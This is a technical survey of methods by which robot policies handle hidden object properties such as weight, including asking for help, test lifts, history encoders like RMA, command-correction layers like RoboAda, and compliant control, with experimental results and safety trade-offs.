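The problem is worse for large containers. A closed 60-litre storage box might weigh 5 kg if it holds bedding and 40 kg if it holds books. If the robot's limit is 20 kg, a model that looks only at the box must either approve both loads and risk overloading the arm, or reject both even though the bedding is within the limit.

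*LEASH* (2026), a safety layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, applies one written safety policy to the planner and to three separate checking gates. This should catch a planner that ignores the policy, but if the planner and the gates all estimate weight from the same picture, they can all make the same mistake.

A model can ask a person, decline the task, or have the robot test the object first, so it doesn't have to decide from the image alone whether the robot can handle the object safely.

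Asking works when someone nearby knows the answer. "It's full of books" gives the model what the picture could not, and it can then apply the payload rule as usual. The cost is an interruption. If *p* is the probability that the box is too heavy, *H* the cost of a failed lift and *c* the cost of asking, a question that reliably prevents the failure is worthwhile when

*pH* > *c*.

If one closed box in 20 is too heavy, the robot should ask whenever a failed lift would be more than 20 times as bad as the interruption. Dropping a box of books beside someone's foot easily meets that condition, unlike dropping a cushion.

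To apply this rule, a model has to detect its own uncertainty, and agreement between its guesses is a poor guide to that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten estimates of the carton's mass differed by at most 50 g, but an empty carton of that size could weigh almost a kilogram less than a full one. A robot that asked for help only when its estimates disagreed would not ask about the carton. It would do better to estimate a range of plausible weights and check whether any would be dangerous.

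Declining the task is the simplest option when nobody is available to ask, and it suits cases where a mistake could injure someone. A robot that refuses to handle any closed container is safe but not very useful, so a fair test has to count unnecessary refusals as well as safety violations.

Robots can often test an object instead of relying on pictures or words. The reasoning model could command a 1 cm lift, and a force sensor in the wrist would distinguish 5 kg from 40 kg before the box was high enough to do much damage. ER 2 can already call functions that a developer defines, so a developer could give it the sensor reading through a tool. The test lift has to be gentle, though, because the robot performs it before the weight is known.

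## How can a policy infer hidden properties from its own recent interaction?

A robot can detect a heavy load without a force sensor, because the same command moves a heavy object and a light one differently. A policy that receives its recent commands and the resulting motion can adjust to a weight that isn't visible on camera. Such policies can adjust only after the robot has touched the object, and they do so most reliably for loads like those in training.

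### What recent motion reveals

The low-level controller in many arms acts roughly like a spring that pulls the gripper toward its target position. If the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, a 0.5 kg object makes the gripper settle about 5 mm below its target, and a 2 kg object about 20 mm. A network can infer the weight from the target and the measured height together, but not from the measured height alone, because a sagging arm looks the same as one with a lower target.

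Many motions leave a property undetermined even after contact. In a slow push, the resistance is *μmg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction with the table. A 3 kg box with a coefficient of 0.4 and a 2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.6 both resist with 11.8 newtons. If the robot accelerates the boxes at 1 m/s², the forces become 14.8 and 13.8 newtons, which reveals the difference in mass. Engineers say this push "excites" the mass. Hyland and colleagues point out that pushing an object along a table cannot reveal the height of its centre of mass. To find that height, the robot has to tilt the object.

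Some adjustments don't require an estimate of the hidden property. *Ctrl-F* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that outputs the force to apply to an object. When researchers changed the object's mass during a task, the commanded force always changed in the right direction. The policy received neither the mass nor any force measurements, but it did receive the object's position, and it pushed harder when the object drifted from its planned path. Training with a mass that changed mid-task made no difference. When holding a box between two palms, the policy added about 18 newtons per extra kilogram, and 85–90% of that was inward pressure, which prevents a slip but could crush a fragile box.

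### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A history encoder is a network that turns recent observations and commands into an estimate of the current conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, used one to help a 12 kg four-legged robot walk with unknown loads on unknown ground. They trained it in simulation in two phases:

1. The simulator sets 17 quantities, including the payload, its position, friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into eight numbers, *z*. The walking policy receives *z* along with the robot's state and previous command, and the two networks learn together by trial and error. Because *z* reflects the true conditions, the policy can learn to walk differently with different loads.
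2. A real robot has no access to the true values. A second network, *φ*, therefore learns to estimate *z* from the last 50 states *x* and commands *a*, which cover half a second:

*ẑ*ₜ = *φ*(*x*ₜ₋₅₀, *a*ₜ₋₅₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).

The simulator supplies the correct *z*, so training can minimise the squared difference between *ẑ* and *z*. The researchers collected the data for this phase while the robot walked with the second network's own estimates. These were poor at first, so the data included the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate, which data from flawless walking would have lacked. On the real robot, all weights stay fixed. The second network updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy issues 100 commands a second.

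Estimating *z* avoids part of the problem with the two boxes, because the robot doesn't need to tell apart combinations of mass and friction that call for the same action. In simulation, with conditions that changed during each run, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A version that estimated the physical quantities themselves succeeded in 56.5%, and a policy given the true values succeeded in 76.2%. A single policy trained to handle every condition without an estimate succeeded in 62.4%.

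The real robot carried up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight, with a high success rate, although training had only covered loads up to 6 kg. Each test consisted of about five trials. Without the second network, the robot rarely fell with more than 8 kg on its back, but it didn't move forward.

Later work applied the idea to handling objects. *Rapid Motor Adaptation for Robotic Manipulator Arms* (Liang, 2024) uses it for robot arms. *SplitAdapter* (2026) adds a history encoder to a humanoid's box-carrying policy and estimates the box's mass separately from changes in the robot itself. Otherwise, the encoder could confuse a heavy box with a weak motor.

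### Adapting in context

In-context adaptation means that recent observations in a policy's input change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, the robot learns what to do from a demonstration or instruction. In the other, which includes RMA, it uses its own interaction to infer how its body and surroundings respond. A video of someone packing a jar can teach a robot where the jar goes, but the robot has to handle the jar to find out how heavy it is.

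RMA uses the last half second of interaction, while *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gives one walking policy a memory of up to about 18 seconds. The policy was trained in simulation on 100,000 randomly generated robots. On ten simulated robots absent from training, it covered 96% of the distance to a goal on average, compared with 78% for a policy that received a description of each robot's body but had a memory of only 64 steps. In tests on real robots, LocoFormer adjusted its gait when researchers added weight, and it took 7 to 8 seconds to start walking properly after they cut off a robot's lower legs.

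Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer, has published little about how much weight its models can handle. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports adaptation "within milliseconds to minutes" but gives no payload figures. NVIDIA's customer page *Robotics and Edge AI* states that Skild AI's model adapts to payloads of up to 1.5 times the robot's body weight, but does not describe a test.

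Some VLAs now have memory too. A simple way to add it is to include the most recent action chunks in the policy's input, but the policy can then learn to copy the last chunk and ignore the rest. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that failed this way, matching its training data well but performing its tasks poorly. The report's remedy is to draw the remembered chunks from random points in the recording during training.

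*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) showed a real robot changing its approach after a mistake. Its VLA remembers past images and joint positions. It was trained on recordings in which the robot failed and a person then demonstrated a correction, such as grasping chopsticks lower or pulling a fridge door from the other side. The policy learned to switch after a failure, and did so much better than a version trained on the same corrections without a memory. Neither task varied an object's weight. For longer tasks, the system also keeps a written summary, which tends to leave out failed attempts. This keeps the summary short, but could also remove the information that a jar was too heavy to lift.

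### Learning when to regrasp

Kajitsuka and colleagues studied objects that look identical but balance differently. They labelled which object each demonstration used, without measuring any object's properties, and gave each object one adjustable number, *d*. They trained a network to predict the next 14 observations, covering 1.3 to 1.8 seconds, from recent observations, the planned commands and *d*. Training adjusted the network and the values of *d* together, so *d* came to represent whatever made the objects respond differently. They then trained a policy on the same demonstrations with *d* as an extra input.

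During a task, the weights stay fixed and only *d* changes. The robot starts with the value for an evenly balanced object and compares what the network predicted with what happened. It then moves *d* in the direction that would have reduced the error *L*:

*d* ← *d* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*d*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose the network predicts that a lifted bar will stay level, but it tilts to the left. A value of *d* for a bar that is heavy on the left would have predicted the tilt, so *d* moves toward it, and the policy becomes more likely to put the bar down and grasp it further left.

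There were three tasks. A real arm had to place a soft pouch with a hidden weight inside a frame and push a box sideways without turning it. A simulated arm had to lift a bar and keep it level. The baseline was a standard policy that saw the last 0.2 seconds.

| Task | Runs per method | Standard policy | With *d* updated during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a pouch (real) | 27 | 41% | 67% |
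| Push a box (real) | 66 | 48% | 50% |
| Push a box, prediction network retrained (real) | 66 | – | 65% |
| Lift a bar, balance points in the demonstrations (simulated) | 90 | 86% | 92–97% |
| Lift a bar, new balance points (simulated) | 120 | 22% | 30–33% |

With 27 runs, the gain on the pouch is uncertain because the 95% intervals, 25–59% and 48–81%, overlap. On the box, the method barely helped at first because *d* was often wrong and the robot moved its contact point unnecessarily. The researchers then retrained the prediction network on the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, and left the policy unchanged. Success rose by 15 percentage points, so poor estimates had been causing some of the failures.

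A wrong estimate can also cause harm that a policy with no estimate would avoid. In some pouch trials, *d* changed too slowly and still indicated a balanced pouch after the pouch had tilted. The policy then tried to force the tilted pouch into the frame, which the standard policy never did. The camera showed the tilt, but the policy appears to have given more weight to the estimate.

Extending the standard policy's memory to 1.5 seconds, with no other change, lowered its success rate with new balance points from 22% to 7%. LocoFormer benefited from a long memory, but it had trained on 100,000 robots, while this policy had to learn which parts of the past mattered from 75 demonstrations. The 1.5-second window may also be too short to include the first lift when the robot grasps the bar again.

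### Adapting after three attempts

A robot can also learn from complete attempts. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) had an arm push a box to a marker without turning the box much. The robot used a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after an action. At each step, a planner sampled possible actions and chose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal.

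The researchers then hid a weight on one side of the box, or put a cloth that the cameras could see under half of its path. They kept the original model frozen and added small correction networks, some inside it and one at its output. After each of three attempts, they trained these networks on the difference between the predicted and actual camera views. On the real robot, the three attempts supplied only 24 frames of data.

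| Test | Original model | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight, simulated | 0% | 57% |
| Hidden weight, real | 0% | 90% |
| Cloth under half the path, real | 3% | 100% |
| Normal box, after adapting to the hidden weight, simulated | 85% | 54% |

Each real-robot result comes from 30 runs. The simulated result for the hidden weight averages three rounds of adaptation that varied considerably, so success probably depends on what happens in the three attempts. The last row shows that a robot that has adapted to a lopsided box handles a normal one worse, so it also has to recognise when the box has changed.

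Better predictions didn't guarantee better control. Corrections trained on the normal box reduced the prediction error for the lopsided box almost as much as corrections trained on the lopsided box itself. But the robot succeeded in only 6% of simulated runs with the normal-box corrections, compared with 72% with the lopsided-box corrections. A falling prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a robot has adapted well enough to handle a load safely.

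Huang and colleagues would classify this method as parameter adaptation, because it trains network weights during use. Their survey suggests testing what any such method contributes by clearing the memory or restoring the old weights, then repeating the task under the same conditions. If a policy lifts a full carton equally well with its memory cleared, it wasn't using its experience of the carton's weight.

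### Loads outside the training range

A history encoder can infer only the properties it learned to distinguish during training. RMA's training included different fixed payloads but no sloshing liquid, so the encoder had no reason to learn to represent sloshing in the eight numbers it outputs. It still produces an estimate when it encounters something new, without any sign that the estimate is unreliable.

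Performance declines faster outside the training conditions on some tasks than on others. A robot using RMA carried twice the maximum payload used in training. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' box task, the retrained version did almost as well with new weight positions (64%) as with familiar ones (67%), but in bar lifting, success fell by about two-thirds. A prediction error that stays high however *d* changes may be a warning sign. A robot could put the object down when that happens, but the results with the lopsided box show that a low error doesn't make it safe to continue.

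### The risk of the first contact

Every method here needs evidence that the robot can get only by acting, and those actions can fail. In one LocoFormer experiment, a four-legged robot started upright on two legs that had no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked on the third, using its memory of the earlier attempts. A small robot can survive a few falls on a laboratory floor, but a robot can't learn the weight of a glass jug by dropping it, because the jug could break.

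Even fast adaptation with a history encoder may be too slow to save a bad first grasp. An object that slips from the gripper at table height lands before RMA's half-second window has filled with evidence of the slip. The encoder can still help a robot carry an object it already holds.

Deliberate tests carry risks too. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the model had to judge whether an object it was holding was hard. In one run, it loosened its grip slightly to get a clearer touch reading. The test worked, but the object began to slip, and the model tightened its grip just in time to avoid dropping it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) argues that research on handling unknown objects often leaves out mass and friction, and that much work on manipulation doesn't treat safety explicitly.

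### Gentle probing

A robot can limit damage by choosing a first action that is harmless even if its assumptions about the object are wrong. If it first lifts the object only 1 cm and drops it, the object lands at 0.44 m/s. A drop from 1 m would land at 4.4 m/s, with 100 times the energy. Pulling upward with slowly increasing force is safer still, because the object stays on the table until the pull exceeds its weight and cannot fall if the fingers slip before then. The robot can also stop at its payload limit without having lifted anything too heavy.

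The robot in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) closes its fingers in small steps after contact and works out the object's stiffness from how far the fingers move as the force rises, though this doesn't reveal the object's breaking point.

*Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tests a way for robots patrolling industrial sites to estimate the mass of boxes in their way before pushing them aside. The site sets a mass limit, such as 3 kg, above which the robot must not push a box. A four-legged robot with an arm nudges the box for about 2.6 seconds, and a neural network estimates the mass from the force readings. In simulated patrols, robots that tried to push without nudging first approved 55.5% of the heavy boxes. Estimates from nudges reduced violations of the limit to 2.9%, and requiring two nudges to agree reduced them to 1.0%. On the real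 robot, a simpler rule based on peak force gave the right answer for 15 of 20 new boxes.

The second nudge helps most when it comes from a different side. In simulation, nudging an adjacent face reduced the average mass error from 0.72 to 0.64 kg and improved the estimate of the centre of mass. Repeating the nudge on the same face did not improve the centre-of-mass estimate. Much of the remaining error comes from unknown friction. Even a perfect reading of the resistance would leave an average mass error of about 0.64 kg.

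Gentler probes tend to give less accurate estimates. When Hyland and colleagues' arm tips an object, the force it needs falls from a peak toward zero as the object nears its toppling point, so the arm can draw back when the force falls to a chosen fraction of the peak. For their test box, which topples at 17.5 degrees, they used a tenth of the peak, which lets the box lean to about 16 degrees. Drawing back at half the peak would keep the lean near 9 degrees but make the estimates less accurate.

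A robot also has to recognise when it needs to probe an object. *IMBench* (2026) tests this with three identical-looking cubes that weigh 50, 100 and 200 g. The robot must place them in order of weight, and one wrong placement ends the run, so it has to lift each cube before deciding where to put it.

A probe's result is valid only until the load changes. In *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a planning model recorded what it learned about objects as hypotheses and checked them against new observations, so that an old result wouldn't become a fixed rule. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a real legged robot was pushing a 3 kg basket when someone added 1 kg. The robot revised its mass estimate from the basket's response, pushed harder and reached the target.

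## Can a robot correct a fixed policy's commands while it works?

A robot can leave its policy unchanged and adjust only the commands that carry out the policy's plan. In simulation, this recovers much of the success that policies lose to weak motors, delays and hidden loads. There is less evidence from real arms. A robot that relies only on measurements of its own motion may also mistake a person pushing on its arm for a heavy object.

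### Plans and commands

Suppose a policy commands the arm to raise a jug by 20 mm, but the jug is full and rises only 10 mm. The plan to raise the jug by 20 mm is still right, but the command is too small for this arm with this load.

*RoboAda* (Zhang et al., November 2026) adds a layer that rewrites a fixed policy's commands before they reach the low-level controller. The layer needs only the planned commands and proprioception, so it works with existing policies. Rapid Motor Adaptation, by contrast, requires a policy that learned to use the method's estimates during training.

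However, RoboAda only makes the arm follow the original plan more closely, so it can't switch to a different way of handling the object. A policy with the information that the jug was full might grasp it lower or use both arms.

### How RoboAda computes a command

RoboAda first works out how the robot responded to its last commands, using an inverse-dynamics model, a network that takes a motion and computes the command that would have produced it. Zhang and colleagues trained this network on 1,200 runs of the unchanged simulated robot. If the policy commands 20 mm and the arm moves only as far as an unchanged arm would after a 10 mm command, the network outputs 10 mm. This output is called a label, and each step of a task produces one without anyone having to judge whether the task is going well.

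RoboAda then compares three hypotheses about how the label *ν* depends on the command *x*. It does this separately for each of the arm's six directions of movement and rotation:

- Nothing has changed, so *ν* = *x*.
- The robot scales and shifts every command, so *ν* = *ax* + *b*. A weak motor makes *a* less than 1, and a constant push changes *b*.
- The shift depends on the situation, so *ν* = *ax* + *b*(*z*), where *z* includes the arm's position and its recent errors. This covers a load that pulls the arm down only after the gripper has closed on it.

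The layer fits *a* and *b* to the recent labels and gradually forgets old ones. Before it uses a new label for fitting, it checks how well each hypothesis predicted that label. Each hypothesis has a score *L*, which changes after every chunk:

*L* ← 0.6*L* + 0.25 × (sum of the log-likelihoods of the new labels).

The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to e^*L*. Suppose the commands are 20 mm, the labels are 10 mm, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 mm. The hypothesis that the arm moves half as far as commanded gains 0.5 in log-likelihood per step over the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Over a chunk of 16 steps, its score rises by 2 relative to the other, which makes it about 7 times as likely. After a second such chunk, it is about 25 times as likely. Random errors don't consistently favour one hypothesis, so they leave the weights spread out.

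Finally, RoboAda chooses the command that minimises the expected squared difference between the plan and the resulting motion. If *p* is the planned command and *w* is the weight of each hypothesis, the command is

*x* = Σ *w a*(*p* − *b*) / Σ *w a*²,

ignoring uncertainty in *a* and *b*. If RoboAda is certain that the arm moves half as far as commanded, this gives 0.5*p*/0.25 = 2*p*, so it doubles the command. If "unchanged" and "half" are equally likely, it gives 0.75*p*/0.625 = 1.2*p*. An unchanged arm would then overshoot by 20%, and a weak one would still fall 40% short.

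Uncertainty usually makes the correction smaller. If the estimate of *a* is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, RoboAda multiplies the command by about 1.7 instead of 2. A floor on the denominator also limits scaling alone to a factor of about 3.3, and the corrected command can't exceed the robot's normal command range.

A load usually changes *b* rather than *a*. If the held object reduces every upward label by 5 mm, RoboAda adds 5 mm to each upward command.

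### Success in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda on LIBERO with five policies, each with and without the extra layer:

| Policy | Type | Eleven physical shifts | Objects 100 times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 25.1%, 73.2% | 58.0%, 76.5% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 23.5%, 51.9% | 55.3%, 64.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 28.8%, 55.7% | 60.3%, 73.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 35.0%, 71.2% | 63.0%, 72.0% |
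| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 26.8%, 62.3% | 58.5%, 75.0% |
| Average | | 27.8%, 62.9% | 59.0%, 72.4% |

Most of the eleven shifts affect the robot, not the object. They include weaker responses to commands, a softer controller, a six-step delay, constant errors and weak joints. Only two resemble a load: a constant 20-newton downward force on the hand, and a 35-newton force that acts while the gripper holds something. The rise from 27.8% to 62.9% is therefore mainly evidence that RoboAda can compensate for changes in the robot.

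The test with heavier objects is closer to the problem of hidden weight. It multiplies the default mass by 100, which partly makes up for LIBERO's unrealistically light objects and brings the median object to 2.3 kg. The benefit depended on the task. In the group where every task lifts an object into a basket, average success rose from 49.2% to 83.8%. In two other groups, the policies already succeeded in most runs and the average barely changed, though π0.5 dropped from 96% to 87% in one of them.

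At 200 times the default mass, where the median object weighs 4.5 kg, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success only from 36.8% to 45.0%. The gain may be smaller because RoboAda corrects the arm's movement but never the gripper's command, so it can't help if the object slips out of the fingers.

### Comparison with seven other methods

Zhang and colleagues also compared RoboAda with seven other ways to adapt during a task. Six of them use gradient steps to update a network or a correction to the commands, and the seventh uses a history encoder, as Rapid Motor Adaptation does. These are the success rates with Cosmos Policy:

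| Method | Loads and weak joints | All shifts in this test | Objects 100 times heavier | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.3% | 33.0% | 58.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | 36.9% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| AdaJEPA | 35.0% | 39.8% | 62.3% | 93.8% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | 44.7% | 42.5% | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| History encoder | 35.6% | 44.8% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | 53.4% | 45.5% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
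| ALRA | 39.4% | 46.8% | 62.5% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | 62.5% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 66.6% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 95.0% |

RoboAda's lead was smallest on loads and weak joints, where GrBAL came within about 4 percentage points. But GrBAL lost nearly 14 points when nothing had changed. Robots usually work under normal conditions, so a method that disrupts normal operation could cause more failures than it prevents.

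Without a shift, each policy's success rate with RoboAda stayed within 4 percentage points of its usual rate. RoboAda added only about 1 to 2 milliseconds per step on the two WAMs.

The comparison probably favours RoboAda somewhat. Zhang and colleagues had to reimplement all seven methods, none of which was designed for policies that issue action chunks. They did give every method the same labels and delay handling. On one combination of joint faults, GrBAL outperformed RoboAda, 62.5% to 55.0%.

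The weighting mainly prevents the robot from correcting for noise. In a further test under the eleven physical shifts, versions that always used a single fitted hypothesis succeeded about as often as full RoboAda (75–77% compared with 76%). With random errors in the commands, however, the single-hypothesis versions succeeded in only 31–51% of runs, compared with 59% without adaptation and 63% with full RoboAda.

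### Corrections arrive after the first lift

RoboAda sends the first chunk of commands as planned because it has no evidence yet. With 16 commands per chunk at 20 commands per second, that chunk lasts 0.8 seconds. When the robot responds more weakly to commands, RoboAda needs four to six chunks, or about 3 to 5 seconds, to estimate the change accurately.

When the robot grasps a heavy object, the delay starts again, even if RoboAda has already learned how the empty arm behaves. RoboAda therefore can't make the first moment of the lift gentler or firmer.

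A short test before the task removes part of this delay. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, had a simulated arm make 30 small movements in free space before each run. The arm moved along or around one axis at a time, twice forward and twice back, so the commands cancelled out and any net movement indicated a steady outside force. The size and timing of the movements indicated how strongly the arm responds to commands and how far it lags behind them.

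The robot then adjusts every command from the first chunk onward. This raised Cosmos Policy's average success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 61.0% to 89.7% under changes in stiffness, load and delay. The loads were downward forces of 15 or 30 newtons on the arm. Without the correction, the 30-newton load reduced success from 98% to 9%.

This test can't detect the weight of a jug that is still on the table, because the gripper is empty during the movements. Repeating the test just after the grasp would amount to a test lift, with the usual risks of first contact. Liu and colleagues also note that their model doesn't cover loads that change over time.

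### Stronger commands with the same grip

Stronger commands can turn a harmless failure into a drop. Suppose the grip can hold about 1 kg. If the arm's usual commands are too weak to lift a 2 kg jug, the jug stays on the table. If RoboAda strengthens the arm's commands but not the grip, the jug may slip partway up. With a stronger grip, the jug might get high enough to do serious damage if it falls later.

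When a crate exceeds a robot's payload limit, failing to lift it may protect the arm's joints, whereas a correction layer would push them harder. RoboAda keeps each command within the normal range but sets no limit on an object's weight. Its estimates are readable, however, so a developer could convert the estimated shift into an approximate weight and have the robot set the object down if it is too heavy. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

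They also give no guarantee that the corrections remain stable when the robot's response and the next correction affect each other, and they ran no tests on a real robot. They list both as limitations.

### Updating the policy instead

The self-compensating VLA in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) keeps its original weights but adds a small set of extra weights that change during use. This lets the policy learn to produce different commands, so no separate layer has to correct them.

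After each step, the method compares the commanded motion with the actual motion and adds the shortfall to the command to get a training target. If the policy commands 10 mm and the arm moves 8 mm, the target is 12 mm. The robot stores these targets and periodically trains the extra weights on them.

On its own, this rule can keep increasing the target without limit. If an arm always moves 80% as far as commanded, a 12 mm command moves it 9.6 mm. The 2.4 mm shortfall then raises the next target to 14.4 mm, although the task needed only 10 mm. RoboAda avoids this problem because it compares the motion with the frozen policy's plan, which its corrections don't alter directly. The self-compensating VLA relies on small updates and a penalty that pulls the extra weights back toward their starting values. Removing the penalty lowered π0's average success from 44.2% to 41.8%, with the largest drop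 under a heavy payload.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues built RoboStress, a version of LIBERO that simulates friction, play in the gears, flexibility and incorrect gravity compensation in the robot's joints. Seven scenarios combine these errors to represent wear, temperature changes and a heavy payload. While the gripper holds something, the payload scenario makes the joints more flexible and gives the controller a 20–40% error in its gravity compensation, but it doesn't change any object's mass.

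Lee and colleagues also tested two real arms of the same model, one new and one that had been in use for a year. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate without and with the method:

| Test | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no errors | 97.0%, 95.8% | 91.1%, 92.6% |
| Simulation, heavy payload | 44.1%, 56.8% | 42.3%, 42.8% |
| Simulation, average of seven scenarios | 49.1%, 56.6% | 41.7%, 44.2% |
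| New real arm | 43%, 76% | 40%, 72% |
| Year-old real arm | 43%, 74% | 38%, 71% |

The gains were much larger on the real arms than in simulation. The real arms moved bowls and opened a drawer, and the researchers didn't vary any object's weight. These results therefore support using the method to correct ordinary errors in a low-cost arm, but not specifically errors caused by hidden loads. With a heavy payload in simulation, π0 gained only half a percentage point.

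When Lee and colleagues kept π0 fixed and corrected its commands directly, average success fell from 41.7% to 23.6%. This seems to contradict *RoboAda*, but their correction was much cruder. It subtracted the average error in one chunk from every command in the next.

A fixed correction can make an error worse when the arm changes direction. Suppose an arm that moves 80% as far as commanded falls 2 mm short on a 10 mm movement to the right. If the next command is 10 mm to the left, the correction still adds 2 mm to the right, which reduces the command to 8 mm. RoboAda would estimate that *a*, the fraction of the commanded distance the arm moves, is 0.8 and command 12.5 mm to the left. So the poor result is evidence against a fixed correction, not against correcting commands in general.

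No experiment compares the two methods directly. Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda on joint faults modelled on RoboStress, and the average success rate of their five policies rose from 36.3% to 65.1%. But they had to rebuild the faults themselves, and they left out gear play and joint flexibility.

### Command correction on real arms

*APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an adaptive layer to correct commands without changing the policy or the controller. It continuously adjusts the layer's settings according to the gap between the commanded and actual motion. On a group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 72.1% to 97.9%.

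RoboAda's gains were much smaller on a real arm, in tests with two other policies on three tasks. The largest was in inserting a peg into a hole, where one policy's success rate rose from 20% to 35%. The other policy's success rate on the same task fell from 30% to 25%. These tests didn't involve hidden loads either, but they suggest that RoboAda's gains in simulation may not carry over fully to real arms.

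In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to output the gripper's desired movement and used a simple linear model to convert this into commands. The model keeps adjusting as the arm moves, and they report that the system stayed reliable when they varied the object's weight on a real arm. Developers can't add this model to most existing policies as they are, because those policies output commands, not desired movements.

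The closest real test of a fixed policy with an unknown load is very small, with three trials per controller. In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026) used a pouring policy trained with a cup holding less than 120 g of toy blocks and gave it a 0.85 kg payload. With a soft controller, the arm hit the table in all three trials. A stiff controller succeeded once, and a controller that estimated and compensated for the load succeeded all three times. Unlike RoboAda, this method changes the low-level controller and leaves the policy's commands unchanged.

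### Mistaking a person for a load

A method that pushes harder against resistance could be dangerous if the resistance comes from a person. On an arm with a spring stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a hand that presses down with 20 newtons lowers the gripper by 20 mm, about as far as a 2 kg object would. If the robot assumes it is holding an object, it aims 20 mm higher to compensate. If the hand stays where it is, the force on it doubles to 40 newtons. When the person lets go, the arm jumps upward, because the correction remains until the robot gets new evidence.

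This behavior is inferred, since Zhang and colleagues did not test RoboAda with people or measure contact forces. Its third hypothesis could help if it learned that the extra force occurs only when the gripper is holding something. But a person can also push on an arm that is carrying an object.

The closest test of RoboAda was a sudden sideways push of 200 newtons on the gripper. After the push, Cosmos Policy completed the task in 57.1% of runs with RoboAda and 45.0% without RoboAda. This counts as an improvement in the test, but if the push came from someone trying to keep the robot away from a child, completing the task could be the worse outcome.

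Jaszczuk and colleagues tested the underlying confusion on a real arm. Three people pushed the arm while it carried loads of up to 1.2 kg or nothing at all. The robot was supposed to compensate for loads but become compliant, meaning that it gives way, whenever a person pushed. One version used only force estimates, and another also used a 3D camera view. The table shows how often the robot was compliant during a push:

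| Type of push | Force only | Force and 3D view |
|---|---|---|
| Various directions, no load | 91% | 95% |
| Vertical, no load | 25% | 94% |
| Various directions, with a load | 82% | 96% |
| Vertical, with a load | 34% | 98% |

The version without a camera had the most trouble with vertical pushes because they act along the same line as an object's weight. Jaszczuk and colleagues warn that if a robot misclassifies a push, it could compensate for the push when it should yield.

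The force-only version was an adapted load detector, so its design may explain part of the gap. But in simulation, a trained network that received only forces still missed 225 of 1,155 pushes, while one that also had the 3D view missed 50. The camera therefore adds useful information, but on the real arm the better version still failed to be compliant in about 4% of measurements taken during contact.

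The opposite mistake is also possible. *LiHRA* (2025) presents a dataset for monitoring risks around robots, including movements with a box in the gripper, and notes that an unexpected payload can distort force estimates and hide a collision. A robot that attributes every unexpected force to a person would avoid pushing back, but would also give way under a heavy pan and might lower it onto whatever is underneath.

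## Can force sensing and compliant control limit the harm of a wrong estimate?

Compliant control can keep a wrong estimate from producing a large force even if the policy never changes its commands. It works best at keeping the robot from pressing too hard on a table, a drawer or a connector. It does less to prevent drops and spills, and it makes heavy loads harder to carry.

### Why a position target can produce a large force

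Suppose a policy lowers a mug toward a table, but the target position is 20 mm too low. After the mug touches the table, the low-level controller keeps pushing it toward the target, like a spring. Some controllers also add up the error over time, so the force grows until the object moves, the object breaks, or the motors reach their limit.

Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper with properties that an engineer can choose:

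*M* d*v*/d*t* + *Dv* + *Kx* = *F*,

where *x* is the gripper's displacement from its target, *v* its velocity relative to the target, and *F* the outside force. *M* is the apparent mass, *D* the damping and *K* the stiffness. When the arm is at rest, only the spring term remains, so *F* = *Kx*. The same equation gives the contact force from a wrong target and the sag under an unexpected load:

| Stiffness | Force if the target is 20 mm too low | Sag under an extra 2 kg |
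|---|---|---|
| 400 N/m | 8 N | 49 mm |
| 1,000 N/m | 20 N | 20 mm |
| 10,000 N/m | 200 N | 2 mm |

Halving the stiffness halves the contact force and doubles the sag, so no single setting is good for both.

Low controller stiffness also does little to reduce the force of the first impact, which depends mainly on the arm's mass and speed. If an arm with an effective mass *M* of 6 kg hits a surface with a stiffness *K* of 50,000 N/m at a speed *v* of 0.1 m/s, the force peaks at about 55 newtons (*v*√(*KM*)), almost regardless of the controller's stiffness. Only a slower approach or a lighter arm reduces that peak much.

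### Letting a vision-language model choose the stiffness

In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) vary the stiffness during the task. Their system combines three parts that run at different speeds:

- About once a second, a vision-language model receives camera images, the instruction and force readings. It decides whether the arm is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and chooses a stiffness for each direction. Its prompt asks for high stiffness in free motion and low stiffness in contact.
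- About three times a second, an unmodified VLA outputs the next movements.
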